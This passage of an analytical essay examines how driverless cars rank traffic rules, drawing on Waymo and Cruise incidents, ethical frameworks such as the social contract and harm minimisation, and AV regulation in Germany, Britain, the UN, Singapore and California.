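California's freeway ban of 11 November covers both testing and operating driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" because they had kept entering active construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the corrective work after May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency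 vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo replied that the US 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated". It has paused freeway rides in all its markets but still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

The dates make it hard to call these entries "isolated". Twelve of the 13 in spring happened on two days, and three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary. One misinterpreted set of cones can therefore send several cars among the workers before anyone at the company intervenes.

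On 6 November, Waymo tried to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. The last three entries in the table are from three days later, and on 19 November Waymo filed another recall, for 4,488 vehicles. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This description emphasises perception more than the summer report did, but it doesn't rule out a ranking error, since a car can fail to avoid a lane it has recognised as closed. In late November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

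### An officer hidden from view

A second recall on the same day concerned officers directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo had followed an officer's directions at a junction before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer and the car was involved in a collision. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for hand signals.

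The car gave the officer priority while the officer was visible, but it probably stopped applying the instruction too soon. If an instruction applies only while the officer is visible, it lapses when a bus drives between the officer and the car, and a lower-ranked rule such as "go on green" takes over. A human driver would remember the instruction and wait. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, but the public description doesn't identify which rule the car was following when it moved.

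### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

In the school-bus and freeway cases, cars moved when they should have stayed put or kept out. Waymo had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) reports that a power cut turned off traffic lights across the city and that videos showed robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

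Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, which is a reasonable rule, but they sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

A backlog of this kind grows quickly. If 30 agents each take half a minute to answer, they can handle 60 requests a minute. If 90 arrive every minute, 300 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next one will wait five minutes. Many cars also send requests at the same time because the same power cut affects all of them.

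The main fault was that the cars put getting confirmation ahead of clearing the junction, even when confirmation was slow to arrive. They had a suitable rule and used it to cross thousands of junctions. Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or how long cars waited, so it can't show how much of the congestion these waits caused. As the blackout went on, the company had its cars pull over and park. It later announced an update that would give them more information about power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

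This failure and the Austin one show why remote assistance is hard to design. Cars that ask for help more often can avoid some of their own mistakes, but they depend more on agents who may answer late or wrongly.

### Flooded streets

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed, and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on faster roads, and warns that a car can lose control in such water.

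The car had detected the danger, so perception can't be the whole explanation. Either the rule for possible flooding only required the car to slow down, or it required a stop and something else outranked it. That could have been the risk of being hit from behind, since stopping in a lane is more dangerous on a fast road. Waymo doesn't say whether the rule was too weak or was outranked.

Waymo's interim remedy did not change that decision. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles and kept them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This avoids the conflict instead of resolving it, and it works only if Waymo can predict where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets.

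### Cruise's crash in 2023

The most serious injury in these cases happened before the Waymo recalls described here. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

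Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump because it gets the car out of traffic. In its recall report that November, Cruise said its collision-detection software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and lost track of the woman.

The main fault was therefore in perception, which led the car to apply a rule meant for a different kind of crash. But the car's priorities could have been set to allow for such a mistake. A car that has just hit something it can't identify should rank staying still above clearing the lane, because blocking traffic for a few minutes does far less harm than driving over someone. Cruise updated its 950 cars to stay still in similar crashes. The investigation can't show how often the cars would have misjudged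 other collisions, since crashes of this kind are so rare.

### How do these failures compare with crash rates?

Waymo answers most criticism of this kind by pointing to its crash record. According to Potter, by November 2026 it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A year earlier, it had reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

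The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. But in the same article, the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. A fleet can have more crashes at a lower rate if it drives many more miles.

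These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall. We can learn much less from them about the failures above, because most of those caused no crash and so aren't counted. A dangerous situation can also have little effect on a fleet's average if it is rare. If 1% of a fleet's driving became ten times as dangerous as the rest, the overall crash rate would rise by only 9%, which would turn Waymo's 18 injury crashes into about 20.

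Violations per mile can mislead in the same way. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, so the 12 citations linked to the school-bus ranking come to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. But a car meets a stopped school bus on very few of those miles. It would be more useful to compare the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars passed illegally with the share that human drivers pass illegally on the same streets.

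Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane entries that led to its November recall, but this is also weaker evidence of low risk than it may seem. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, all 11 would still avoid one about 5% of the time. The true risk is probably far lower, but 11 entries are too few to show that, especially when several happened at the same closure.

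## What justifies putting one rule above another?

After its cars drove past stopped school buses, Waymo changed its rules so that keeping out of a bus's way no longer ranked above staying stopped for it. Almost nobody would object to that change, but people disagree about other rankings, and a developer who has to defend one to a regulator or an injured cyclist needs a reason for it. Most of the reasons offered appeal to existing law, the least expected harm, a scoring function that a government sets, or public judgement.

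Two cases help to compare them:

- **The slow cyclist.** An AV travelling at 13 m/s (29 mph) catches up with a cyclist riding at half that speed. It can pass with enough room only by crossing a solid centre line, and the oncoming lane is empty as far as it can see. Staying behind costs 77 seconds per kilometre.
- **The two people.** A pedestrian steps out too close for the AV to stop. It can miss the pedestrian only by swerving into the oncoming lane, where it may hit a motorcyclist.

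### Existing law as a social contract

D'Amato and colleagues, a group from Ford and Stanford University, argue that traffic law, court decisions and general legal principles together form a social contract for driving. In their view, a car that meets its duties under this contract has met its ethical duties too. They rank those duties in three levels:

1. Maintain the duty of care to every road user.
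2. Avoid harm.
3. Follow the traffic code.

The code comes last, but the car may break it only to avoid an imminent collision when no lawful manoeuvre would do so. Breaking the code must also do less harm than obeying it, and must not breach the duty of care to anyone else.

These conditions come from the legal defence of necessity, in which a driver admits breaking the law but argues that doing so prevented a greater harm. Florida's jury instructions, for example, require a real and imminent danger that the driver did not intentionally cause and had no other reasonable way to avoid. In *People v. Morris* (1987), which involved reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California appeal judge wrote that a citizen can't be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The three-level order is narrower than this defence. An AV carrying a bleeding passenger would have to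 keep to the speed limit because it faces no imminent collision.

To turn the order into software, D'Amato and colleagues give the car a duty-of-care margin, the smallest acceptable distance to another road user. When a collision is imminent, the planner looks for a trajectory in this sequence:

1. It tries to avoid the collision while obeying the code and keeping its margin to everyone.
2. If it can't, it may come closer than the margin to the hazard, meaning the person or object it is about to hit.
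3. If that fails, it may break the code, provided that it stays outside everyone else's margin and ends up driving lawfully again or in a safe state.
4. If nothing avoids the collision, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to reduce the impact, still staying outside everyone else's margin.

In effect, the planner ranks

keeping clear of uninvolved people > not hitting the hazard > obeying the traffic code

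In the case of the two people, the AV therefore brakes in its own lane and hits the pedestrian if it cannot stop in time. If the oncoming lane were empty, it would cross the line to avoid the pedestrian. Who is to blame for the hazard does not affect this choice, because the hazard could be a careless adult, a small child or a falling tree.

The ban on shifting harm rests mainly on individual rights. The car owes each person a separate duty of care, so helping the pedestrian can't make up for breaching the duty to the motorcyclist. D'Amato and colleagues cite the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who concluded that it is wrong to violate one person's rights for a better overall result. One of those colleagues, the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, adds two arguments in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). The first is that people who follow the rules should be able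 to expect a safe journey. The second is that nobody can predict a crash well enough to know that hitting the bystander would do less harm.

The ban can be too strict, because it forbids entering the margin around a person as well as hitting them. Suppose the margin is one metre and a swerve would take the AV past the motorcyclist at 80 centimetres. The AV then has to hit the pedestrian, even though swerving would have hurt nobody. D'Amato and colleagues warn against overly large margins for this reason. The ban also doesn't settle what the AV should do when two people step out at once, since both are then hazards.

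The slow cyclist is an easier case under this view. No collision is imminent while the AV follows at a safe distance, so it has to stay behind unless the traffic code contains an exception. If the cyclist suddenly veers into its path, the AV may move into the empty lane. A Texas court reached a similar conclusion in *Leming v. Texas* (2016), holding that drivers may leave their lane to avoid a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane, when doing so is prudent.

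Prakken also argues, in D'Amato and colleagues' summary, that the demands of law and ethics almost completely coincide because both serve safety and efficiency, and that case law removes many of the apparent conflicts. For instance, it can excuse a driver who runs a red light to get an injured person to hospital. But Prakken gives examples of driving that is illegal and still socially acceptable, such as passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but nothing is coming. Passing the slow cyclist is much the same, so it is one of the few cases where, on his account, law and ethics differ.

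Existing law can also encourage unethical driving. Himmelreich (2018) points out in *Never Mind the Trolley* that American damages depend on the income a victim's dependants have lost. A company that wants to limit its payments therefore has a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones. An equal duty of care would rule this out, but the same legal system creates the incentive.

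### The least expected harm

The main rival view is that the car should do whatever is likely to hurt people least. D'Amato and colleagues trace its use for AVs to a 2014 proposal by the engineer Noah Goodall. The view is appealing because most people would want a strong reason for making a choice that injures five people when another would injure one.

To apply it, the AV multiplies the probability of each outcome by its severity and adds up the results for each manoeuvre. Suppose that braking in its lane is certain to hit the pedestrian, with a 20% chance of a serious injury. Swerving has a probability p of hitting the motorcyclist, and a hit would have a 60% chance of causing a serious injury because the AV will have braked less. The expected number of serious injuries is 0.2 for braking and 0.6p for swerving, so the AV should swerve if p is below one in three.

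The answer therefore depends on a number the car can't estimate precisely. At an estimate of 30% the car steers towards the motorcyclist, and at 37% it stays in its lane, yet the motorcyclist's own reaction could change the true figure by far more than seven points. The social-contract view also requires predictions, because the planner has to judge whether a collision is imminent and whether the other lane is clear. But it doesn't require predicting how badly each person would be hurt.

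The philosopher Patrick Lin raised a different objection, which D'Amato and colleagues also cite. If an AV has to hit one of two cyclists and only one wears a helmet, the helmeted cyclist is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm aims at that one, which punishes people for protecting themselves. The objection becomes more pressing as perception improves, because a car has to recognise a helmet before it can make this choice.

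A supporter of harm minimisation could reply that developers can compare whole policies instead of single crashes. A policy of hitting helmeted cyclists might do more harm overall if it discouraged people from wearing helmets. The supporter could also reply that developers can leave personal traits out of the calculation and count only factors such as impact speed. Both replies address the penalty for wearing a helmet, but under either one the motorcyclist may still be hit for someone else's benefit.

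Whether the AV should cross the solid line to pass the slow cyclist depends on what counts as harm. If only injuries count, it should usually stay behind, although drivers stuck behind it may lose patience and overtake dangerously. If delay counts too, it should cross when the time saved outweighs the added risk. In this calculation, the line matters only as evidence of danger. Road engineers often paint solid lines where drivers can't see far enough to overtake, so even when the lane looks empty, the AV should allow for a danger beyond its view.

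### A goal function set in public

Someone has to decide how to weigh a minute of delay against a risk of injury. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) proposes that governments do this by setting an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores how good or bad a car's behaviour is. Legislators would adopt the function after public consultation and tests in simulation, and revise it using evidence from the road. Countries could choose different values, and manufacturers could still give their cars a sporty or comfortable style within the function's limits.

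The function can score who acts, what they do and how the event unfolds, as well as the outcome, so a legislature could include a very large penalty for steering towards a bystander. Reed and colleagues think that people have to write the function because software can't learn ethical principles from examples of driving. Language models can now give ethical reasons for a manoeuvre, which has weakened that argument, but their reasons have no democratic authority.

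The proposal follows a 2020 report by an expert group for the European Commission. Three of the paper's authors helped write the report, which recommended that AVs at least not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving. It also called for careful thought about when they might be allowed to break traffic rules.

To find out whether people agree on such cases, Reed and colleagues looked at responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which had 178 respondents. On speeding, some said an AV should never exceed the limit. Others would allow it briefly, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived, and some suggested a maximum of five or ten seconds. On mounting the pavement, support depended on the purpose:

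| Reason for mounting the pavement | Support among respondents |
|---|---|
| To avoid a collision | A majority, as a last resort |
| To let an emergency vehicle pass | A small majority, at low speed |
| To keep traffic moving | About a third |

Reed and colleagues conclude that detailed rules can't settle questions of priority and that a goal function should. But much of the disagreement is about values, and turning those values into numbers doesn't resolve it and may only make it harder to see.

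Suppose a function assigns one penalty point for each second of delay and a million for a serious injury. Passing the slow cyclist saves 77 points over a kilometre, so the AV crosses the line whenever it estimates the added risk of a serious injury at less than 77 in a million, or about one in 13,000. That result would alarm many people who found both weights reasonable. A fleet that made 1,300 such passes a day at that level of risk would seriously injure someone about every ten days.

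The best answer to this objection is to publish the consequences along with the weights. Simulations could show voters how often the cars would cross the line and how many people they would probably injure. People would still disagree, but they would understand what the weights would lead to.

A public function therefore gives no fixed answer to either case. It is justified by how people chose it. Himmelreich supports this general approach, arguing that AVs pose mainly a political problem. Because people disagree deeply about right and wrong and will continue to, a society needs a fair way to reach a compromise more than it needs one person's solution to a dilemma. Reed and colleagues reject the opposite approach, an "ethical knob" that lets each passenger choose whether the car favours its occupants or other people. A passenger who chose the selfish setting could cause a pedestrian's death.

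### What the public thinks

The Moral Machine, an online experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known attempt to measure public opinion on these questions. It showed participants from around the world pairs of fatal outcomes and asked which one a self-driving car should choose. In one example, a car whose brakes have failed can either stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it.

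The answers varied between cultures. D'Amato and colleagues report that American participants tended to prefer that the elderly, the obese and people with criminal records die, and doubt that such results can be called ethical. A majority can be prejudiced, and the people it would sacrifice have good reason to reject its choice.

Himmelreich questions whether such dilemmas describe real driving. They assume that the car can't avoid a crash but can still choose who dies, and these conditions rarely occur together. At low speed the car may have time to choose, but hitting a wall would probably only injure its passengers. At a speed that would kill them, the car may have too little control to choose. The dilemmas also treat every outcome as certain, whereas a real car can only estimate probabilities.

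Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, asked the British public about more plausible situations. They wanted to find out whether a community's values could form the basis of a goal function. They analysed 1,502 survey responses about a self-driving bus and held two workshops with 15 people in total. In the survey, people rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 10:

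| Statement, shortened | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| The bus should not cross double white lines to overtake a cyclist doing 14 mph | 7.7 |
| It should swerve across double white lines to avoid a pedestrian | 7.3 |
| It should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even at some risk to its passengers | 7.0 |
| If it can't avoid hitting another vehicle, it should protect its passengers first, even at others' expense | 5.2 |

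The first two results match the three-level order closely. Respondents wanted the bus to obey the line when only time was at stake and to cross it when someone was in danger. They agreed much less about who should bear the harm in a crash. Most respondents came through Facebook, so the averages may not represent the country.

The workshop participants were stricter and thought the vehicle should always obey the rules of the road. The researchers call this difference intriguing and want more work on it. It may come partly from the scenarios used in the workshop. In one, a bus edged into traffic to save time, and in a variation it moved past a red light for an ambulance. Participants did not have to choose between a broken rule and an injured pedestrian in either case. Even so, one participant who thought the bus should not break the law added that it would never move if a traffic light was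 stuck on red.

When a dog ran in front of the bus and a moped was following too closely behind, at least one workshop participant preferred to put the moped rider at risk because the rider was breaking the rules. Few developers would want to program that preference. Under the social-contract view, the bus still owes care to people who have broken the rules.

Reed and colleagues found that opinions on many topics differed too much to allow agreement on a mathematical description of how the vehicles should behave. This is a significant setback for the goal function, since Reed was also lead author on the 2021 proposal. A legislature could still adopt such a function by majority vote, as it does with tax rates that many people dislike.

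### Why everyday choices may matter more

Himmelreich thinks rarity is no reason to dismiss fatal dilemmas, because a large enough fleet will eventually meet them. But he argues that ordinary situations deserve more attention than they get, for two reasons. A human driver can judge by feel how much to slow down at a crossing, but a developer has to specify it. The developer's choice also applies to every car with that software.

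The harm a small risk causes depends on how often it is taken. If passing a cyclist slightly closer adds a one-in-ten-million chance of injuring them, a driver who passes five cyclists a day would cause one extra injury about every 5,500 years on average, while a fleet that passes 100,000 a day would cause between three and four a year.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) also use the example of passing a cyclist in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. They showed 18 AV experts a video of a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The oncoming lane was empty, and the car's passenger had to get to a meeting. Only one expert, a specialist in AV law, said the car should stay behind, while at least six said it should overtake.

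Some of those six thought that a car following closely would make the cyclist uncomfortable, and others that a slow queue would create new risks, so they weren't simply valuing time above the law. The experts overall put safety first, but they used it to argue both for following and for overtaking. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts treated compliance with the law as conditional, to be set aside when it conflicted with safety or with practical concerns such as traffic flow.

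Unlike the experts, the British survey respondents leaned against breaking the rule in a very similar case. The comparison is rough, because the experts were mainly asked what the car would do, and only some volunteered what it should do. Some experts also assumed that a human driver could take over. But if experts really are more willing than the public to break this rule, a developer who consults only experts will build a car that many people think drives wrongly.

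### Where the four agree and where they diverge

The table separates the slow cyclist from an emergency in which the cyclist falls in front of the AV.

| Justification | Cross the line to pass a slow cyclist? | Cross an empty lane to avoid a fallen cyclist? | Swerve towards one person to avoid another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social contract | No, unless the law has an exception | Yes | No |
| Least expected harm | Only if the benefit exceeds the added risk | Yes | Yes, if the expected harm is lower |
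| Public goal function | Depends on the weights | Yes, under any plausible weights | Depends on the weights |
| Public judgement | Mostly no in the British survey | Probably yes, judging by the answers about a pedestrian | No clear agreement |

All four support breaking a traffic rule when doing so prevents a collision and endangers nobody else. A developer can therefore rank avoiding a collision above lane keeping without settling any deeper question.

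Some of the other differences arise because the answers are of different kinds. The social contract and harm minimisation are views about what the car should do, while a goal function and public judgement are ways of deciding what it should do. The two kinds can be combined. For example, a legislature could write the three-level order into a goal function, or voters could choose to minimise harm.

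No procedure removes the conflict between the two people. Better prediction would weaken Gerdes's point about unpredictable crashes, but the motorcyclist would still have a right not to be drawn into the crash. Even if it were certain that swerving would break one person's arm and save another's life, D'Amato and colleagues would forbid it, while minimising harm would require it. Many people would find that ban hard to accept, but much easier to accept if both people were likely to die.

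The disagreement about the slow cyclist is easier to resolve because lawmakers can change the rule. One of Suryana and colleagues' experts pointed out that British drivers may already overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph in this situation. The cyclist in the example is travelling at about 14.5 mph. If the threshold were 15 mph, the AV could pass legally, and the remaining question would be whether it could see far enough ahead to pass safely.

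## Who sets the order, and who answers when a car breaks a rule?

Lawmakers can change the rule on overtaking a slow cyclist, but until they do, someone has to decide what an AV behind the cyclist may do. Legal systems differ in who makes that decision and who is held responsible for it. Responsibility matters because the police cannot fine a driver when the car has none.

### Germany: the car stops and asks a person

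Germany's law on autonomous driving took effect in July 2021. The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), covers the case where an AV can continue its journey only by breaking traffic law:

1. The car stops in the safest place it can reach and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to a "technical supervisor" and sends the data needed to judge them.
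3. The supervisor decides whether to release a manoeuvre.
4. The car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

The supervisor may also prescribe a manoeuvre. The car must then check the manoeuvre and stay stopped if it would endanger anyone. The supervisor has to be a named individual, not a company, but may look after several cars and needn't watch them constantly.

The government's explanation of the bill gives an example very similar to the blocked lane. An obstacle stands on a two-lane road with a solid line, and human drivers go round it one by one after checking for oncoming traffic. The government expected that AVs would not at first be able to handle every such situation themselves, so a person would assess the manoeuvre.

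Under the original bill, the supervisor had to release a manoeuvre once the car had displayed it and the data allowed an assessment. Parliament's transport committee tightened this in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021). The supervisor must now assess the manoeuvre, and release it only if it doesn't endanger road safety. In effect, German law ranks

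not endangering people > obeying traffic law > continuing the journey

and lets a human swap the last two for a single manoeuvre. Neither the supervisor nor the company may move the first. But the law sets no threshold for "endanger", and every pass round an obstacle carries some risk, so the supervisor has to choose one.

Asking a person needn't take much staff time. If each of 1,000 cars meets such an obstacle once every five hours, and each decision takes 30 seconds, the fleet needs 100 minutes of supervision an hour, which two people could just about provide. A citywide power cut would overwhelm them, as it did Waymo's remote assistants in San Francisco.

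A supervisor can't approve a swerve in the half-second after a child steps into the road. For such emergencies, the law requires the car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming something, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

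An AV should therefore hit an empty parked car rather than a pedestrian. When the choice is between a pedestrian and a motorcyclist, the law rules out some reasons for choosing but doesn't specify which person to hit. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, by the law firm CMS, points out that the law doesn't expressly forbid comparing the number of people at risk. It is also unclear whether wearing a helmet counts as a personal characteristic. The government kept the provision general because it thought any list of specific dilemmas would be incomplete.

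German law also avoids some conflicts by keeping AVs off the roads where those conflicts would arise. If a car can't follow the traffic rules at certain places, those places can't be part of its approved operating area. The government's examples include level crossings without barriers. The industry association Bitkom wants a single national office to approve these areas. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) also argues that adding neighbouring roads shouldn't count as a new approval each time if the safety concept hasn't changed.

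Several parties answer for what the car does. The manufacturer must declare that the vehicle meets the legal requirements, the keeper (usually the operator) must ensure that the supervisor's tasks get done, and the supervisor must assess each manoeuvre. If the authorities revoke an approval, the cars stay off the road during any appeal. According to a summary of the enacted law by the US Library of Congress (2021), the keeper must also record how often and when supervisors authorised alternative manoeuvres. An investigator can therefore find out whether a person approved a particular crossing of a solid line.

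### Britain: safe enough and legal enough

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no equivalent step-by-step procedure. The government can authorise a vehicle only if satisfied that it can drive itself "safely and legally". The Act defines driving legally as driving with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so the test limits the risk of breaking traffic law instead of treating the law as a hard constraint.

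If that threshold were one infraction per 10,000 miles, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week could commit 200 infractions a week without exceeding it. An average rate also doesn't distinguish mistakes from programmed violations. A car programmed to break a rule whenever a particular rare situation arises could have the same rate as one that occasionally misreads a sign.

The Act requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make AVs at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to improve road safety in Great Britain overall. The government published a draft in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). It treats a careful and competent driver as better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence found the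 standard too low, while others thought a higher standard would delay the benefits of AVs.

The draft has ten principles. The first is that AVs should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, and others cover hazards, predictable behaviour, vulnerable road users and emergency services. Collenette and colleagues simulated a "morally bankrupt" car that obeyed every legal duty but ignored all the Code's advice. Including the whole Code in the first principle could help to exclude such a car.

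The tenth principle limits companies' use of local custom as a defence. If a company uses data from human drivers to show that its car is safe, the data should come from unimpaired, undistracted drivers who "follow traffic rules". Evidence that most people roll through junctions or exceed the speed limit would therefore be a poor defence of an AV that does the same.

However, the draft doesn't rank the ten principles. Suppose an AV is waiting at a red light with an ambulance behind it. The first principle favours staying behind the line, but the eighth, which requires the car to interact safely with emergency services, might favour moving. Respondents and workshop participants told the government that a careful and competent driver shows general behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, but they gave no clear definition that would settle the conflict.

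The government also decided against a numerical safety target. Small trials can't produce enough data to test one, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle has been authorised. Without a target, the officials who authorise vehicles have considerable discretion over which behaviour is good enough.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The full regulatory framework should follow by late 2027, as Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) reports. Once the framework is in place, the company responsible for keeping an authorised vehicle up to standard will answer for the vehicle's compliance with the principles.

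### The United Nations regulation

A UN forum approved global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported, but the main regulation isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 in the countries that haven't objected or opted out.

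There are two instruments because countries approve cars differently. Under the regulation, a government authority reviews a vehicle before it goes on sale. The "global technical regulation" also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the global technical regulation doesn't automatically change American law, and that the US government will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

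The UN Regulation and the global technical regulation (GTR) both require AVs to comply with traffic law and to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must demonstrate this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. According to Sidley, the draft GTR also requires that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the car must try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. Neither requirement sets a numerical threshold or specifies when the car may break a traffic rule.

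The draft regulation also limits unreasonable disruption to traffic, a sensible requirement that could be too strict if officials take it literally. In April 2026, Britain proposed clearer guidance, under which a car joining from a slip road could make others adjust their speed and this would count as normal interaction (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Without such guidance, a developer might build a car that never merges into busy traffic because merging would disrupt someone.

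Evaluators can check in detail whether a car obeys traffic rules. In a pilot of less autonomous cars, apparently in China, they developed 398 criteria for this, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But a car can fail one criterion because it is meeting another, so the criteria still need an order of priority.

### Singapore and California

Singapore's TR 68, a technical reference for AVs, marks some road rules as not applying to them. This is more transparent than letting each company drop the rules it considers irrelevant. It works for rules that make no sense without a human driver, such as the advice on tinted glasses that Collenette and colleagues left out of their program, but less well for the rule against crossing a solid line, which would then stop applying on clear roads too.

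California has mostly acted after violations happen. Before July 2026, its police couldn't ticket a car with no driver, so the officers who watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in San Bruno had nobody to cite. Under Assembly Bill 1777, an officer can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the company must report to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours.

The notice carries no fine. It matters because the DMV controls the company's permit and can restrict where, when and how many cars operate without shutting down the whole service. The freeway ban of November 2026, for example, still let Waymo carry passengers on city streets. But the DMV imposed that ban because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, so it doesn't show what follows an ordinary notice for an illegal turn.

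The same law lets emergency officials send a company an emergency geofencing message. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. A car at 25 mph covers 1.3 kilometres in that time, so some cars may reach a fire before they receive the instruction. Cars therefore still need to respond to hoses, sirens and hand signals on their own.

Also in July 2026, the US Department of Transportation called on companies to stop AVs obstructing first responders. Developers have to decide which other rules may give way to that aim. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses partly because their software ranked keeping out of priority vehicles' way above staying stopped. If a company responds to the department by ranking that rule first, its cars could make the same mistake.

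In 2021, Germany's upper house asked for an express requirement that AVs clear the road for vehicles with flashing blue lights and sirens and follow police officers' signals. The transport committee's amendments didn't add one, so AVs have to follow the general traffic rules in both cases.

The blocked lane shows how differently these systems treat the same manoeuvre:

| Place | What lets the AV cross a solid line to pass an unloading van | Who answers if it crosses wrongly |
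|---|---|---|
| Germany | A supervisor's release, if the law has no exception | The manufacturer, keeper or supervisor, depending on whose duty failed |
| Britain | An exception in traffic law, if crossing is necessary and the road is clear | The company responsible for the authorised vehicle |
| California | Nothing, unless signs direct traffic across | The manufacturer, through a notice and its permit |

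### How penalties change what companies build

Suppose that each month a fleet crosses solid lines 1,000 times to get past stalled vehicles, always briefly and with the road clear, and illegally passes five school buses. If every violation carries a $500 fine, the crossings cost the company $500,000 and the school-bus violations cost it $2,500. The cheapest way for the company to reduce its fines is to make its cars wait behind every stalled vehicle, even when that blocks a fire engine. Fixing the school-bus fault might cost more than it would save in fines.

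Equal penalties also discourage useful violations. If a company expects the same fine whether its car crosses a line to avoid a fallen cyclist or to save time, it has less reason to program the car to treat the two cases differently, unless it can rely on a defence of necessity.

Even if nobody punishes violations, crashes and bad publicity still harm the company. But stopping in a cycle lane to let a passenger out rarely causes a crash that anyone traces to the car. The passenger and the company save time, while cyclists bear the risk of moving into traffic. A developer under commercial pressure would probably rank convenience above keeping the cycle lane clear.

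Fines designed for individual drivers may have little effect on a fleet. Suppose a robotaxi earns $30 an hour, so waiting 30 seconds costs its operator 25 cents. If police catch one violation in 1,000, a $500 fine costs the operator an average of 50 cents per violation, so waiting is cheaper. If they catch only one in 10,000, the average falls to 5 cents, and breaking the rule is cheaper than waiting. Regulators can raise this average by using the cars' own records, which make detection far more likely.

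But a company whose records lead to fines has a reason to record less. German law reduces that problem by specifying when the keeper must store data, including when a supervisor intervenes and when a car swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly. Regulators could also punish missing records more heavily than most of the violations those records would reveal.

A better penalty would grow with the danger and duration of the violation. The company would then have a reason to keep any crossing of the line brief and to cross only when the road was clear. For a fault that affects a whole fleet, setting a deadline for the fix and restricting the fleet in the meantime may work better than hundreds of separate fines. Unlike fines, the restriction also protects people until the fault is fixed.

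### How much companies disclose

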